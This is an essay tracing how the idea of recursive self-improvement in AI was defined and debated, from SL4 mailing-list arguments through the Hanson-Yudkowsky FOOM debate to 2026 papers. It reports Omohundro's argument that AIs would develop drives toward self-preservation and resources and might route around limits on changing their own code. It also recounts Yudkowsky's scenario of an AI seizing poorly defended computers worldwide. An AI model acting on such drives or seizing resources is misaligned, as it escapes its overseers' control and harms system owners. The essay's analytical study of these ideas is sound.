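In *Is there a model for RSI?* (15 June 2008), Matt Mahoney, a programmer known for his work on data compression, asked for a simulated world in which agents make themselves more intelligent, or better by some other suitable measure. He ruled out genetic algorithms, in which agents change at random and survive according to an outside test they didn't choose. He also ruled out simulations in which agents receive outside information on how to improve, writing that "They have to figure it out for themselves".

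Perry's program and EURISKO would not have qualified, since Perry had chosen the test and Lenat had edited the heuristics.

Mahoney listed arguments for and against RSI. In favour, he estimated that human genes hold only about 10 million bits of information while a brain can learn about a billion, so people should be able to understand their own "code". Against it, he argued that a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity. He also argued that an agent able to "reliably produce or test a more intelligent agent" would already be that intelligent. He knew of no non-evolutionary model of RSI in humans, animals, machines or software, and he asked why anyone should believe that people were about to achieve it if nobody could get even simple agents to improve themselves.

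The lack of a model is weaker evidence against recursive self-improvement than it seems. Agents simple enough to simulate in 2008 may have been too simple to show the effect, as Yudkowsky and Gingell would both have expected. But this defence also means that nobody can test the idea in advance with a simple simulation.

Stuart Armstrong offered a model he called "crude" and "simplistic". Judging from Mahoney's answer, its agents started out artificially crippled and then removed the limitation. Mahoney objected that this was RSI only if the crippled agents could tell whether their offspring had lost the limitation, and that they could never surpass the original, uncrippled agents. Armstrong admitted that his model left a "big hole" because it didn't show whether the same thing could work at human level or above. He thought people would find out only by trying.

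They also disagreed about how an AI could prove itself more intelligent than people. Earlier messages had suggested winning an election or making a blockbuster film. Mahoney replied that voters and filmgoers judge as a group, and that the group is more intelligent than any one person. Such a test could not detect an intelligence greater than that of all humanity. Yet people can judge things they can't produce, as cinema audiences do when they recognise a good film.

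Mahoney next suggested that some problems are hard to solve but easy to check, which further weakened his original argument. A computer can multiply two 1,000-digit prime numbers in a fraction of a second, but nobody knew a practical way to recover the primes from the product. An agent could therefore confirm that another agent was better at factoring without being able to do it itself. His other examples included proving theorems, finding a shorter program that reproduces a snapshot of Wikipedia, and winning at chess. In the chess version, an agent makes a randomly altered copy of itself, the two play, and the loser dies.

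He saw problems with this too. The copy might cheat, for instance by killing its opponent after losing its queen, and progress would end once the agents had solved chess completely. They could factor ever larger numbers instead, but Mahoney argued that "there are no provably hard problems". In his view, people call a problem hard because many others have failed at it, so an agent that solves it shows only that it is slightly better than they were. His claim is too strong, because mathematicians have proved that some problems, including chess generalized to boards of any size, take exponentially more time as they grow. But Mahoney was right that a hard class of problems also contains easy cases, and that an agent choosing its own test problems has to tell them apart.

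In his last version, the agents make up the problems themselves and compete to the death. Mahoney thought this would fail because a random copy is usually worse than its parent, and the contest would not detect intelligence well enough to compensate. Suppose, for illustration, that nine copies in ten are one point worse than their parent and one in ten is a point better. If the better agent wins with probability *p*, the average change per generation is 0.1*p* − 0.9(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.9, so the agents improve only if the better one wins more than 90% of the time. An agent that wins just 60% of single contests will win a best-of-101 match about 98% of the time. Mahoney had therefore found a practical difficulty, which a longer test might remove, but had not shown that such a process was impossible.

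### A machine that builds a more complex one

The claim about Turing machines had a more definite answer. The algorithmic complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. When another subscriber, Mark Nuzzolilo, took Mahoney's claim as a starting assumption, Peter de Blanc gave a counterexample:

1. A machine builds a copy of itself with a model number one higher than its own. The copy does the same, and so on forever.
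2. Call the first machine's complexity *K*. Only finitely many machines have complexity *K* or less, because there are only finitely many programs that short.
3. The series is infinite and all its machines are different, so it must contain a first machine, number *N*, with complexity greater than *K*.
4. Machine *N* − 1 has complexity *K* or less, and it builds machine *N*. It has therefore built something more complex than itself.

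Thomas McCabe replied two days later that this was correct but "isn't really the point". Mahoney's claim was nearly true. A known theorem limits the complexity of a program's output to the sum of the program's complexity, its input's complexity and a small constant. De Blanc's machines stay within this limit because their complexity rises extremely slowly. A model number of a billion takes only about 30 bits to write.

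McCabe objected that algorithmic complexity is the wrong thing to measure. A billion PCs are hardly more complex than one, since a program can describe them as one PC repeated a billion times, but they can do vastly more computing. Similarly, a fast sorting program can be as short as a slow one. McCabe added that the limit is irrelevant in practice because any real device takes in very complex input from the world, which Mahoney had excluded from his model.

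### Mahoney's attempt at a definition

On 14 September 2008, Mahoney told SL4 that he had written a "(rather trivial) recursively self improving program", along with a draft paper that tried to define RSI rigorously. A subscriber named Denis objected the next day that "rewriting itself" was a poor basis for a definition, because there is no real distinction between program and data in a computer. Denis gave the example of a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi puzzle by keeping a list of the remaining steps. The list might look like a program that constantly rewrites itself, but the program that manages the list never changes.

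Mahoney agreed. He now thought that, by the definitions in his paper, a program that rewrites itself was no different from any program that has a goal and would do better with more running time. He asked, "So how could RSI be defined in a meaningful way?"

He tried sorting examples. He might count knowledge about how to accumulate knowledge, books on how to write books, computer-aided design of software and faster computers, and genetic engineering for larger human brains. He would not count machine learning, human education, evolution, the development of language and culture, or economic growth. He proposed that self-improving agents differ because they use only information available at the start, know their goal, and can test their own progress towards it. In the other cases, the agents' goals differ from what the system favours. Evolution, for example, favours competitive fitness, while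 animals want to eat, have sex and stay alive.

Mahoney's rule doesn't fit his own examples. Engineers who design a faster computer measure how their test chips behave, and they don't have those measurements at the start. Strictly applied, the rule would exclude any human or machine that learns from an experiment.

On another mailing list that month, Rene de Visser suggested measuring a system by its output minus the resources it used, divided by those resources. Mahoney (2008) replied that a one-line program printing "paperclip" forever would then count as intelligent. Somebody has to decide which output is useful, and he thought people could not do this for output above their own level of intelligence, which is why he asked so much of the agents' own test. O'Regan had raised much the same problem with Yudkowsky in 1999.

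In October Denis suggested treating self-improvement as an ordinary problem, in which a universal problem-solver looks for a better version of itself. The solver would find the shortest program specifying a problem, then look for an equivalent program that could run on the available computer. No program can find the shortest program in every case, so Denis thought no computer could apply the solver to itself. Denis's solution was to give the solver knowledge about the problems that actually occur, which are far fewer than the possible ones.

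### The growth claim in the LessWrong entry

LessWrong's wiki still has an entry on the term. *Recursive Self-Improvement*, last edited in May 2025, defines RSI as "the property of making improvements on one's own ability of making self-improvements". This describes an optimiser that works on its own code, but does not specify how fast it improves.

The editors settle that question in the entry's next paragraph. They write that an agent that only improves itself gets "a linear succession of improvements", but if it can improve its ability to improve itself, "each step will yield exponentially more improvements". They give no reason for this and present it as if it followed from the definition, but it is a prediction about how hard the later improvements will be.

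One of SL4's subscribers had already suggested a way to keep the two apart. In *simplistic models of capability growth*, Hines (2009) asked people to write their assumptions about growth as equations, so they could ask each other, "Are you using THIS mental model?" In his first model, capability *c* rises by a constant amount *k* for each unit of effort *e*, or *c*′ = *ke*. If people supply a steady effort, growth is linear. Now suppose, going beyond Hines's model, that the AI supplies effort equal to its capability. Then *c*′ = *kc*, and growth is exponential, as the LessWrong editors expect, but only while *k* stays constant. If improvements get harder to find, as in Hanson's 1998 model, *k* falls, and if *k* is inversely proportional to *c*, growth is linear again.

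The other half of the claim, that improvement without recursion is linear, doesn't follow either. Yudkowsky's two examples of weak self-improvement, evolution and human culture, had both sped up.

If exponential growth is part of the meaning, some disagreements about the future become disagreements about what the term means. Later in the entry, the editors report Hanson's view that improvements will mostly accumulate slowly. He is predicting slow RSI by their definition, but no RSI by their claim about growth. Another text from the same wiki, quoted in *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*, summarises Yudkowsky's view that when a process is turned on itself, we should "either see it flatline, or FOOM", and a process that flatlines doesn't yield exponentially more at each step.

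METR (2026), a group that measures the abilities of AI systems, lists LessWrong among those that count any feedback from a model's capabilities to its improvement as RSI. This classification fits the first sentence of the LessWrong entry, but not its claim about growth.

Other glossaries separate the process from its result. AI Impacts' *Glossary of AI Risk Terminology and common AI terms* calls the rapid rise to superhuman level the "intelligence explosion" and describes RSI as the cause people usually imagine. Toby Ord goes further in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, using RSI to cover cases where intelligence explodes, where progress only speeds up by some multiple, and where the gains "quickly fizzle out". Hanson and Yudkowsky could both accept this usage and still disagree about RSI.

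The LessWrong entry also excludes all human progress so far, which the editors call "a type of self-improvement, but it is not recursive", because people still have the brains they had fifty thousand years ago. Without better brains, the editors argue, new discoveries would eventually take more knowledge than a person can acquire in a lifetime. This may be a good reason to expect human progress to stall, but a process can be recursive even if it eventually stalls. The entry's first sentence seems to include human culture, which Hanson had called self-enhancing in 1998, but this passage excludes it.

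### How "seed AI" changed

The surviving revision history of LessWrong's entry on seed AI shows old and new wording together, in order but without dates. An early version defined a seed AI as "the starting point for a recursively self-improving AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Editors later changed this to an AGI that improves itself by rewriting its own source code "without human intervention". In the current entry, the AGI improves itself by "recursively rewriting" the code.

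The word "recursively" now modifies the rewriting instead of the improvement. A program could rewrite itself repeatedly without getting any better at it, as Yudkowsky had realised when he planned his "self-swallowing" programs. The phrase "without human intervention" is a larger change. It excludes EURISKO, in which Lenat kept intervening, although Yudkowsky had once called EURISKO the best existing example of a seed AI. It also excludes most of the development that Yudkowsky described in 2002, in which programmers and the AI would work together on the AI's code.

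The editors also replaced the comparison that explained what made a seed AI special. An early version contrasted it with people, which said they can learn mathematics but "cannot increase their ability to learn" because they have no drugs or brain implants that would do so. Editors first replaced people with Cyc and IBM's question-answering system Watson, which programmers improve by hand, and later replaced the whole comparison with a short history of machine learning. The original comparison was doubtful, because people do learn how to learn, but readers could at least use it to test whether something was recursive.

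A claim about safety changed in a similar way. An earlier version included an argument that a seed AI with a friendly goal, if it could predict well enough, would "remain safe indefinitely" because it would refuse any change that altered the goal. The current entry drops this argument, which readers might have questioned, but keeps its conclusion by describing a seed AI as "becoming smarter within its original purpose".

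An editor eventually marked the page as out of date because it still described the Singularity Institute as trying to build a seed AI. In February 2025, according to the history of the Alignment Forum's *Intelligence explosion* entry, an editor replaced its first paragraph with one Yudkowsky had written for Arbital, a different site. Anyone who quotes a wiki definition without the version's date may attribute it to the wrong people and decade.

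### Four test cases

The definitions are easier to compare when applied to the same four cases. In the first, a student discovers that self-testing works better than rereading, and then learns everything faster, including new ways to study. In the second, a compiler compiles its own source code, producing a faster copy of itself. In the third, a genetic algorithm randomly changes a population of designs and keeps those that score best on a fixed test. In the fourth, an AI rewrites the code it learns with and uses the new code to plan its next rewrite.

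Two research papers from October 2026 offer stricter definitions than the communities do. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) defines RSI as requiring an AI system to take part in modifying itself, keep the changes, and use the revised system both for its work and for later improvement. The paper covers many working methods, including some that update a model's parameters and others that revise its memory or code. Mahoney's claim that nobody had a model of RSI therefore no longer holds, though his question about who supplied the test still applies. These methods also make another sentence in the LessWrong entry look dated, which says that neural networks would have "a harder time self-improving".

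*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) adds the condition that an RSI system can revise its update function, the procedure that uses feedback to change its inductive bias (the assumptions that steer what it learns). The revised function then guides later changes. In ordinary meta-learning, or learning to learn, the bias changes but people have fixed the procedure for changing it. The paper's definition is close to Yudkowsky's strong self-improvement. It doesn't require growth, since it also covers cycles in which the system accepts no revision.

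| Definition | Student | Self-compiling compiler | Genetic algorithm | AI that rewrites its learning code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahoney, September 2008 | Unclear, since his examples point both ways | No, it doesn't test its own progress | No | Only if it can test itself and needs no outside information |
| LessWrong, first sentence | Yes | Barely, since it only gets faster, and only once | No | Yes, if it gets better at rewriting |
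| LessWrong, with the growth claim | No | No | No | Only while its gains keep multiplying |
| LessWrong on seed AI | No | No | No | Only if it is an AGI and works without people |
| *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* | Fits, except that a student isn't an AI | Fits, except that a compiler isn't usually an AI | No, it changes the designs and not itself | Yes |
| *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* | Fits, except that a student isn't an AI | No, its procedure stays the same | No | Yes, if the new code guides later updates |

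The genetic algorithm meets none of these definitions because its way of searching never changes. But a small addition would let it satisfy the first sentence of LessWrong's. If it also adjusted how often it makes random changes, and kept the settings that produced better designs fastest, it would be improving its ability to improve. It would probably find the best setting quickly and gain nothing from further adjustment, so a system can satisfy that sentence without being impressive.

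Keeping and using a change is a weak test of recursive self-improvement, as the compiler shows. Its faster copy applies the same rules as the original, so when the copy compiles the same source code again, it produces a program identical to itself, with no further improvement.

A student who finds better ways to study is recursively self-improving under definitions that count study methods as part of the learner, because the student has improved what they use to improve. Under definitions that count only the brain, the student has merely learned something, and people would have to alter their brains to qualify.

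For the AI that rewrites its learning code, the definitions differ on conditions that have little to do with the loop itself. Suppose a company has such an AI, its engineers check each change, and each round of changes helps a little less than the one before. The company has achieved recursive self-improvement under LessWrong's first sentence and both of the 2026 papers, but not under LessWrong's growth claim. Mahoney's answer would depend on how much the engineers had told the AI.

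## The term reaches print and public debate, 2006 to 2008

While subscribers to the SL4 mailing list argued over what "RSI" meant, the term was reaching people outside the list. It appeared in print in 2007 in *Levels of Organization*, a technical chapter for AI researchers. Yudkowsky's chapter on AI in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008), edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Cirkovic, then brought it to readers interested in disasters in general.

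Yudkowsky had drafted the chapter, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", two years earlier. In a version dated 31 August 2006, he wrote that as of January 2006 he could find "no existing major works to cite" on the subject (Yudkowsky, 2006). He thanked Hanson and Goertzel, among others, for their comments, though both had expected slower growth than he did.

### Brains that stay the same

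Yudkowsky wrote in the book that an AI might become more intelligent extremely fast, and that the obvious reason to suspect this was "recursive self-improvement (Good, 1965)". Yudkowsky was crediting Good with the idea, but Good had not used the phrase or described a machine rewriting itself, though a reader could easily conclude from the citation that he had.

In a fuller version of the passage, which a later reader dated to around 2006, Yudkowsky wrote that humans "do not recursively self-improve in a strong sense". People do improve themselves by learning and practising, and their discoveries help them make more discoveries. But he reasoned that discoveries come from the brain, which nobody has rewritten and which is much the same as it was 10,000 years ago. In the printed chapter he kept this reason but applied the words "not in a strong sense" to natural selection instead. He compared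 natural selection to a heater under a boiling pot, which stays the same however hard the pot boils. Sexual reproduction made evolution faster without giving it foresight, and in his view language and science had likewise left the brain's basic design unchanged.

Yudkowsky had drawn this same distinction between strong and weak self-improvement in 2002, and it was still under discussion while he was writing the chapter. In July 2006, in an SL4 thread titled "strong and weakly self improving processes", he told Eric Baum, who wrote *What Is Thought?*, that many of his own opinions had changed since *Levels of Organization*, but the chapter suggests that his view of this distinction had not.

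People have not improved the brain, the deepest part of the process, but that doesn't show that the brain is what limits progress. People went from early farming to nuclear reactors with the same brain, so there was a great deal to gain from improving everything else.

### Fermi's pile

Yudkowsky used the first nuclear reactor to explain how AI might take off suddenly after decades of slow research. Enrico Fermi's team built it in a Chicago squash court in 1942. The reaction depended on *k*, the average number of neutrons from one fission that cause another, which plays the same part as *r* in the earlier examples. The physicists added uranium and graphite a layer at a time, and *k* crept upwards. While *k* was below 1, pulling out a control rod made the radiation rise a little and then level off. On 2 December *k* reached 1.0006, and the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes for 28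 minutes, a roughly 16,000-fold increase.

Yudkowsky concluded that there is a huge difference between an AI whose improvements each lead to 0.9994 more on average and one whose improvements each lead to 1.0006 more, even if its programmers need only a small step to get from one to the other. He also warned against judging the speed of a finished AI by the speed of AI research, since physicists took years to build a nuclear pile whose reactions happened in fractions of a second.

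But *k* alone didn't determine how fast the reaction in the pile grew, just as *r* alone doesn't determine how fast a system improves itself. Fewer than one neutron in a hundred came out late, by about ten seconds on average, but they lengthened the average generation to a tenth of a second. Without them, Yudkowsky noted, the same *k* would have doubled the intensity every tenth of a second instead of every two minutes. Slow steps, such as experiments, could slow an AI's self-improvement in the same way.

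### Hall's community of scientists

Hall addressed the sceptics' charge that unlimited self-improvement is a "bootstrap fallacy". He agreed that the learning programs built so far had all got stuck at a disappointingly low level, but asked whether every possible program must get stuck too.

Hall used "universality" for the level of ability at which a program can improve itself without limit, and he distinguished it from two things easily confused with it. The first is the ability to build an equal. If people can build an AI as intelligent as themselves, that AI can presumably build another, but each new AI would be only as intelligent as the last. The second is speed. Hall expected computers to become about 1,000 times faster in the decade after the first human-level AI, enough for the AI to take a college course in ten minutes, but it might still be unable to learn anything that a person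 couldn't.

Hall set out arguments on both sides. Chimpanzees learn, but they will never build even a chimp-level AI, and people may have a similar limit. A program also needs strong built-in assumptions, or inductive bias, to learn quickly, and the stronger they are, the fewer things it can learn. On the other side, evolution faces the same problem as AM, because each new structure it finds enlarges the space it has to search. It should have stalled at single-celled life, but it didn't, so it must have some way of keeping the search manageable, which programmers might be able to copy.

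Hall found the example of science the most convincing. A single scientist has a limited memory and lifespan, and may be stuck with the wrong assumptions. A community can try many sets of assumptions until one fits, and Hall could see no upper bound on what it might learn. Anyone who can build one human-level AI can build a community of them, so he concluded that universality is possible. A few centuries of science without a visible limit are only weak evidence that there is none. But the example counters the argument from inductive bias, because the members of a community needn't all share one bias.

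Hall's working example of self-improvement was science, which Yudkowsky had excluded. Both thought that science had not changed anyone's brain, but Hall treated the whole scientific community as the system that improves.

Hall therefore thought unlimited self-improvement would require AIs as capable as research scientists, and enough of them to form a community. He expected the first human-level AIs to be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", because automatic programming was then one of the least developed parts of AI. He estimated that only the world's ten or so largest supercomputers could run one. As a result, he thought any takeoff would be slower, and saw less reason for alarm than Vinge or Bostrom. But the reassurance might not last long, because by his own figures, ten years after such a community formed, faster hardware would let it do a century's thinking in about five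 weeks, at least in fields that need no experiments.

Hall also guessed that the average person falls just short of universality. He based this partly on the fact that only about 1% of people become scientists or engineers. That share depends on how many such jobs there are, so it is weak evidence of how many people could do them.

### Omohundro on why a machine would bother

Neither Hall nor Yudkowsky had explained in much detail why an AI would want to improve itself. Steve Omohundro, whose company Self-Aware Systems was trying to build a self-improving AI, took up this question at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco in September 2007. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, Omohundro (2007) defined a self-improving AI as a system that "understands its own behavior" and can change itself to improve. This resembles Yudkowsky's definition of a seed AI. Omohundro's definition doesn't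 require the system to get better at making improvements, so it covers plain self-improvement as well as the recursive kind.

Omohundro gave the clearest version of his argument in Memphis in March 2008. He argued that an AI with a goal chooses the actions most likely to achieve it. Most actions help once, but making its own software more efficient helps the AI with everything it does afterward. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) therefore expected almost any sufficiently powerful system to be "strongly motivated" to improve itself, even if its only goal was to win at chess.

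Suppose an AI can spend a month making itself 10% more productive. If it has ten years of work ahead, the remaining 119 months will yield as much as about 131 months at the old rate, compared with 120 if it hadn't improved itself. With eleven months left it breaks even, and with less time it should not modify its code. So the motive to self-improve is very general, but it depends on how long the AI expects to pursue its goal and how much work time the improvement takes.

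Omohundro also argued that self-improvement would make AIs more alike. Whatever its original design, a self-improving AI could look for its weaknesses in advance and remove them, and it would end up close to the perfectly rational agent of economics textbooks. Circular preferences are one such weakness. Someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco and Palo Alto to Berkeley could drive in circles forever, wasting fuel. Evolution removes weaknesses only if they come up often enough to matter. Omohundro recalled a bird that attacked its reflection in a car bumper every day for a month, because there had been no bumpers when its ancestors were evolving.

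Such an agent would have four "drives" towards efficiency, self-preservation, acquiring resources and creativity. Omohundro did not think programmers could easily block the drive towards efficiency. If they stopped an AI from changing its own code, it might build another program to do the work, or add a new layer on top of the old code and change that. He published the argument in the proceedings of the Memphis conference as *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008).

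All this concerns motive, and an AI that very much wanted to improve itself might still be no better at it than EURISKO. The same motive could also make it proceed slowly. Omohundro pointed out that a change which subtly altered the AI's goals would, by its present standards, spoil its whole future, so it would want to understand itself thoroughly before changing anything.

Yudkowsky had similarly warned in his chapter that the ability to self-improve "does not imply the choice to do so", and that a well-designed AI might choose to grow more slowly. Omohundro could agree, because by "drives" he meant tendencies that an AI will follow unless its goals give it a reason not to. They differed mainly over whether an AI would normally choose to improve itself.

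### Hanson's UberTool and Engelbart

In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed their argument from ten years earlier on the blog Overcoming Bias. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute later collected the posts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

Hanson opened on 12 November with a puzzle that did not involve AI. Tools can help people improve other tools in a circle, with tool A helping to improve B, B helping to improve C, and C helping to improve A. Hanson asked his readers to imagine a company, UberTool, that finds an especially good circle and keeps its improvements to itself until it is productive enough to "take over the world". He asked what would convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. Bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and Hanson counted no more than three in history that had substantially changed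 the growth of the world economy.

The next day Hanson offered a real example. Douglas Engelbart proposed in 1962 that computers could provide a set of tools for improving one another. He then led a team that built and used such tools. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart never said his team might take over the world, but Hanson thought nobody had come closer to carrying out UberTool's plan. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Its tools did not seem to have made the team radically productive, even at improving those tools.

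Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have gained much from traveling forward in time to see a modern computer. He argued that good tools need thousands of small insights besides the few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why a single AI or a small team of AIs should succeed where UberTool would fail.

In a comment on 16 November, Yudkowsky proposed "recursivity" as part of the reason human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. He meant the speed at which a competitor's output becomes a resource for its next round of work or changes how it is built. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood the word and didn't see why AIs would build on their earlier gains any better than human tool teams. Ten days later Yudkowsky published a post titled "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive".

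### Five levels

In his 1 December post "Recursive Self-Improvement", Yudkowsky explained what he thought the human cases lacked. He divided the work behind any achievement into five levels but admitted that the boundaries were partly arbitrary.

| Level | In people | In a self-improving AI |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognitive: what builds the mind | Natural selection | Its programmers, and later the AI itself |
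| Cognitive: the mind's basic methods | The brain's circuitry | The algorithms it thinks with |
| Metaknowledge: how to find things out | Science, mathematics | Its methods of discovery |
| Knowledge | How gravity works | What it knows about programming |
| Object level: the task in hand | Building a bridge | Writing a better memory algorithm |

A sufficiently advanced AI asked for a chess program would write it much as a human programmer would. Finding a better way to store and retrieve memories than algorithm X is also just a programming task. But if the AI's own memory runs on X, it can install the new algorithm in itself, and the bottom row of the table then feeds into the top one. On 2 December, in "Hard Takeoff", Yudkowsky defined RSI as "an AI rewriting its own cognitive algorithms".

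Engelbart's team never closed this loop. The mouse and hypertext helped people find, share and use what they knew, and may have improved their methods of discovery, but the brains that designed the next tool were no better than those that had designed the last one. Yudkowsky considered this a severe handicap because he thought the cognitive level matters much more than people realize. In his view, people can't observe it in themselves, and it varies so little between them that they would have to look at a chimpanzee to see what difference it makes.

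Both explanations fit what happened. A much larger community later took up the mouse, hypertext and networks, and programmers have used each generation of computers to help design the next. Progress was steady and shared among many companies, as Hanson would expect. Yudkowsky would also expect no intelligence explosion, since nobody had redesigned a brain. Engelbart's failure can't show what would happen if the tool-makers could also rewrite their own minds.

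### Flatline or explode

Yudkowsky wrote that if a complicated chain of improvements feeds back into itself, "it should either flatline or blow up". His examples of flatlining were the self-compiling compiler and EURISKO. A more capable system would go "FOOM", meaning it would become far more intelligent than anything else around within weeks or hours. He thought any outcome in between would need exactly the right rate of diminishing returns.

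Yudkowsky illustrated the feedback with a bond that pays $10 a year. If its owner spends the interest, the total received grows by the same amount each year. If the owner uses the interest to buy more bonds, the money grows exponentially, but it neither flatlines nor blows up because its percentage growth stays the same. Yudkowsky did not think such equations could really describe a self-improving AI, and he relied on history to rule out this kind of steady growth.

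His evidence was that natural selection had found better brains at a steady or rising pace. *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* had from *Homo habilis*. The human brain is only about three times the size expected for a primate of human size. Then, with their brains more or less fixed, people had produced exponential growth in technology. He couldn't see how feeding that process back into the improvement of brains would yield progress at a human pace.

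This is better evidence than he had offered in 1998, when he made nearly the same claim about a single equation. It suggests that evolution had not reached a limit in improving minds by the time it produced humans. It can't show what the returns are beyond that point, where an AI would have to do most of its improving. Yudkowsky conceded that an intelligent designer might meet diminishing returns where evolution had not, but he considered this a small loophole.

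In the comments, Phil Goetz called the claim that growth would either flatline or explode the most important and controversial in the post, and said it was convincing only if nothing in the process held growth back. Another comment pointed out that research in a single field tends to need exponentially more money to keep up the same rate of progress, as chip-making had. Yudkowsky asked for a plausible brake other than diminishing returns, and wondered why the AI wouldn't remove it. But Hanson had proposed diminishing returns as the brake in 1998, and they would be enough to hold growth back.

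In a post from February 2010, which appears in the book among those from 2008, Hanson compared minds to cities because both have a vast number of parts that depend on one another. A city built from scratch could in theory be far better than an old one, but only if its planners knew in advance which changes would work. He thought they never know enough, so cities and minds "best improve gradually".

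Yudkowsky called RSI the sharpest break with the past, but his case for a hard takeoff also had other grounds. In "Hard Takeoff" he imagined an AI that would need fifty years to make the changes it already had in mind. The AI then took over poorly defended computers across the Internet and got perhaps 10,000 times the computing power. Even if that made it only ten times as fast, the fifty years would shrink to five, and every later improvement would run on far more hardware. Yudkowsky noted that seizing the computers "isn't particularly recursive of itself", so a hard takeoff could begin with something other than RSI.

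### Whether the loop was already closed

Yudkowsky complained that many people denied that recursive self-improvement was anything new and told him that humanity was already doing it. He suspected that they liked the sound of the term and wanted to apply it to themselves. He thought it was worth having a term that covered an AI rewriting its source code but not the people who invented farming. In 2002, however, he had implied that evolution and culture were "weakly recursive".

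One commenter, Tim Tyler, replied that he was one of those people. He argued that intelligence had helped to shape brains for millions of years, because animals use their brains to choose mates. He added that culture builds on itself and that the computer industry uses computers to design computers. Tyler thought Yudkowsky missed this because he looked only at the brain alone, when people think with a brain, a culture and machines.

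Yudkowsky replied that mate choice changes which traits succeed but leaves evolution just as blind. No prehistoric woman chose a man because a slight mutation in his visual cortex would make useful mutations possible later. This answers the mate choice example well, but it doesn't apply to the computer industry, where engineers plan ahead and use their products to design the next ones.

Another commenter, Pearson, questioned whether the brain stays constant. People grow new cells in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, and blind people who read Braille devote more of the brain to their fingers. Yudkowsky replied that he meant constant rules for adapting, not constant connections. Pearson answered that nobody knew enough about the brain to say those rules were constant either.

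Hal Finney asked what would make the new memory algorithm "better". It might store more but retrieve it less reliably, or give good answers slowly. Yudkowsky expected an advanced AI to know what its memory was for, so it could weigh these trade-offs. An AI without that understanding would depend on its programmers for most of its progress. O'Regan had got a similar answer in 1999.

### The word and the world

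These disagreements are easier to sort out by comparing what each writer expected to happen, without using the word "recursive". Most of the quarrel between Tyler and Yudkowsky then disappears. Both accepted that people use computers to design computers and that nobody had yet redesigned a brain. Tyler even expected a dramatic change once the loop no longer included people and could run at full speed. They disagreed over whether to call that change the start of recursive self-improvement or a late stage of it, and Yudkowsky's narrower use has the advantage of giving the later stage its own name. Hall and Yudkowsky's disagreement over science is also largely about which system to count as the one that improves.

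Pearson's objection is partly empirical, since experiments could show whether the brain's rules for adapting change. But the results would matter mainly for deciding whether human learning fits the definition. They couldn't be used to predict how fast an AI would improve.

Hanson still disagreed. He accepted that an AI might change its own architecture in more and better ways as it got smarter, but he said that growth of one kind had opened up new ways to grow before, and he asked how similar those cases were to this one. Yudkowsky replied that the new loop was of a different type, and that extrapolating from the old cases was like predicting a bird's flight outside the atmosphere. They needed to know how much an AI gains from rewriting its basic algorithms, compared with gaining knowledge or better tools, and how much of that gain it can find without outside help. Nobody could measure this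 in 2008. An AI that rewrote its own algorithms but still needed thousands of small insights from people would satisfy Yudkowsky's definition and grow at the pace Hanson expected.

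## From philosophy papers to AI companies, 2010 to 2026

Hanson and Yudkowsky ended their 2008 debate without a way to measure how much an AI would gain by improving itself. Over the next seven years, several writers tried to make the question more precise, and each defined self-improvement slightly differently. By 2026, AI companies were using the term for an AI that designs its own successor, and sometimes for one that only helps its developers work faster.

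### The premise Good left out

Academic philosophers had mostly ignored the intelligence explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, thought its "highly speculative flavor" might be to blame, and restated the argument as premises that an opponent could accept or deny. He distinguished three levels. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ is more intelligent than any human, and AI++ is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He then rebuilt Good's argument as a chain from AI+ to AI++:

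1. AI₀, which may be a person, builds AI₁, the first AI+.
2. AI₁ is significantly more intelligent than AI₀, so it can build a machine significantly more intelligent than any that AI₀ could build.
3. Each new machine does the same, and after enough steps the result is AI++.

The second step works only if the ability to design minds keeps up with intelligence. Chalmers called this assumption the "proportionality thesis" and thought it was the most promising place to attack the argument. If each machine is 10% more intelligent than its maker, then after 49 steps the latest is over 100 times as intelligent as the first. In Chalmers's example of how the thesis might fail, a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then a 2.5% gain. If the gains keep halving, no machine gets more than about 21% above the starting point.

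The argument also depends on how one measures intelligence. Chalmers pointed out that if it succeeds on one scale, it almost certainly fails on a rescaled version, such as a logarithmic one. He therefore showed how to make the argument without referring to intelligence. It needs only a capacity G that amplifies itself, such as the ability to write programs, and a capacity H that people care about and that rises when G does, such as some kind of reasoning. In Perry's experiment, skill at route-finding was an H and skill as a "doctor" was a G.

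The proportionality thesis doesn't specify how long each step takes. Chalmers argued separately that AI+ would run on faster hardware than the brain, and claimed only that each step would come within decades. In the August 2026 Forethought paper on intelligence explosions, Toby Ord called the time needed for one round of self-improvement the "generation time". If every generation takes at least six months, for example, capability can still outgrow any exponential curve, but it can't reach infinity by a fixed date, however large the improvements become. Ord expects the steepest growth to end when developers and their AIs can't shorten the generation time any further.

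### What self-improvement earns

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky put less weight on whether a process is recursive and more on what it earns. An AI can spend its mental work on faster computers or better algorithms, which then let it do more mental work. The "returns on cognitive reinvestment" are what it gets back. He sketched three cases, using the *k* of Fermi's pile:

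- In an "intelligence fizzle", *k* is below 1, because returns grow only with the logarithm of the work invested. If 1,000 units of work bring back 3, then investing those 3 as well brings back about 3.001.
- In an "intelligence combustion", *k* is slightly above 1. AIs gradually speed up the whole economy, but none of them contributes more than a tiny part of the progress. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson.
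- In an "intelligence explosion", *k* is well above 1 and each round is short, because the AI can rewrite its software or acquire more computers without waiting for anyone to build a factory.

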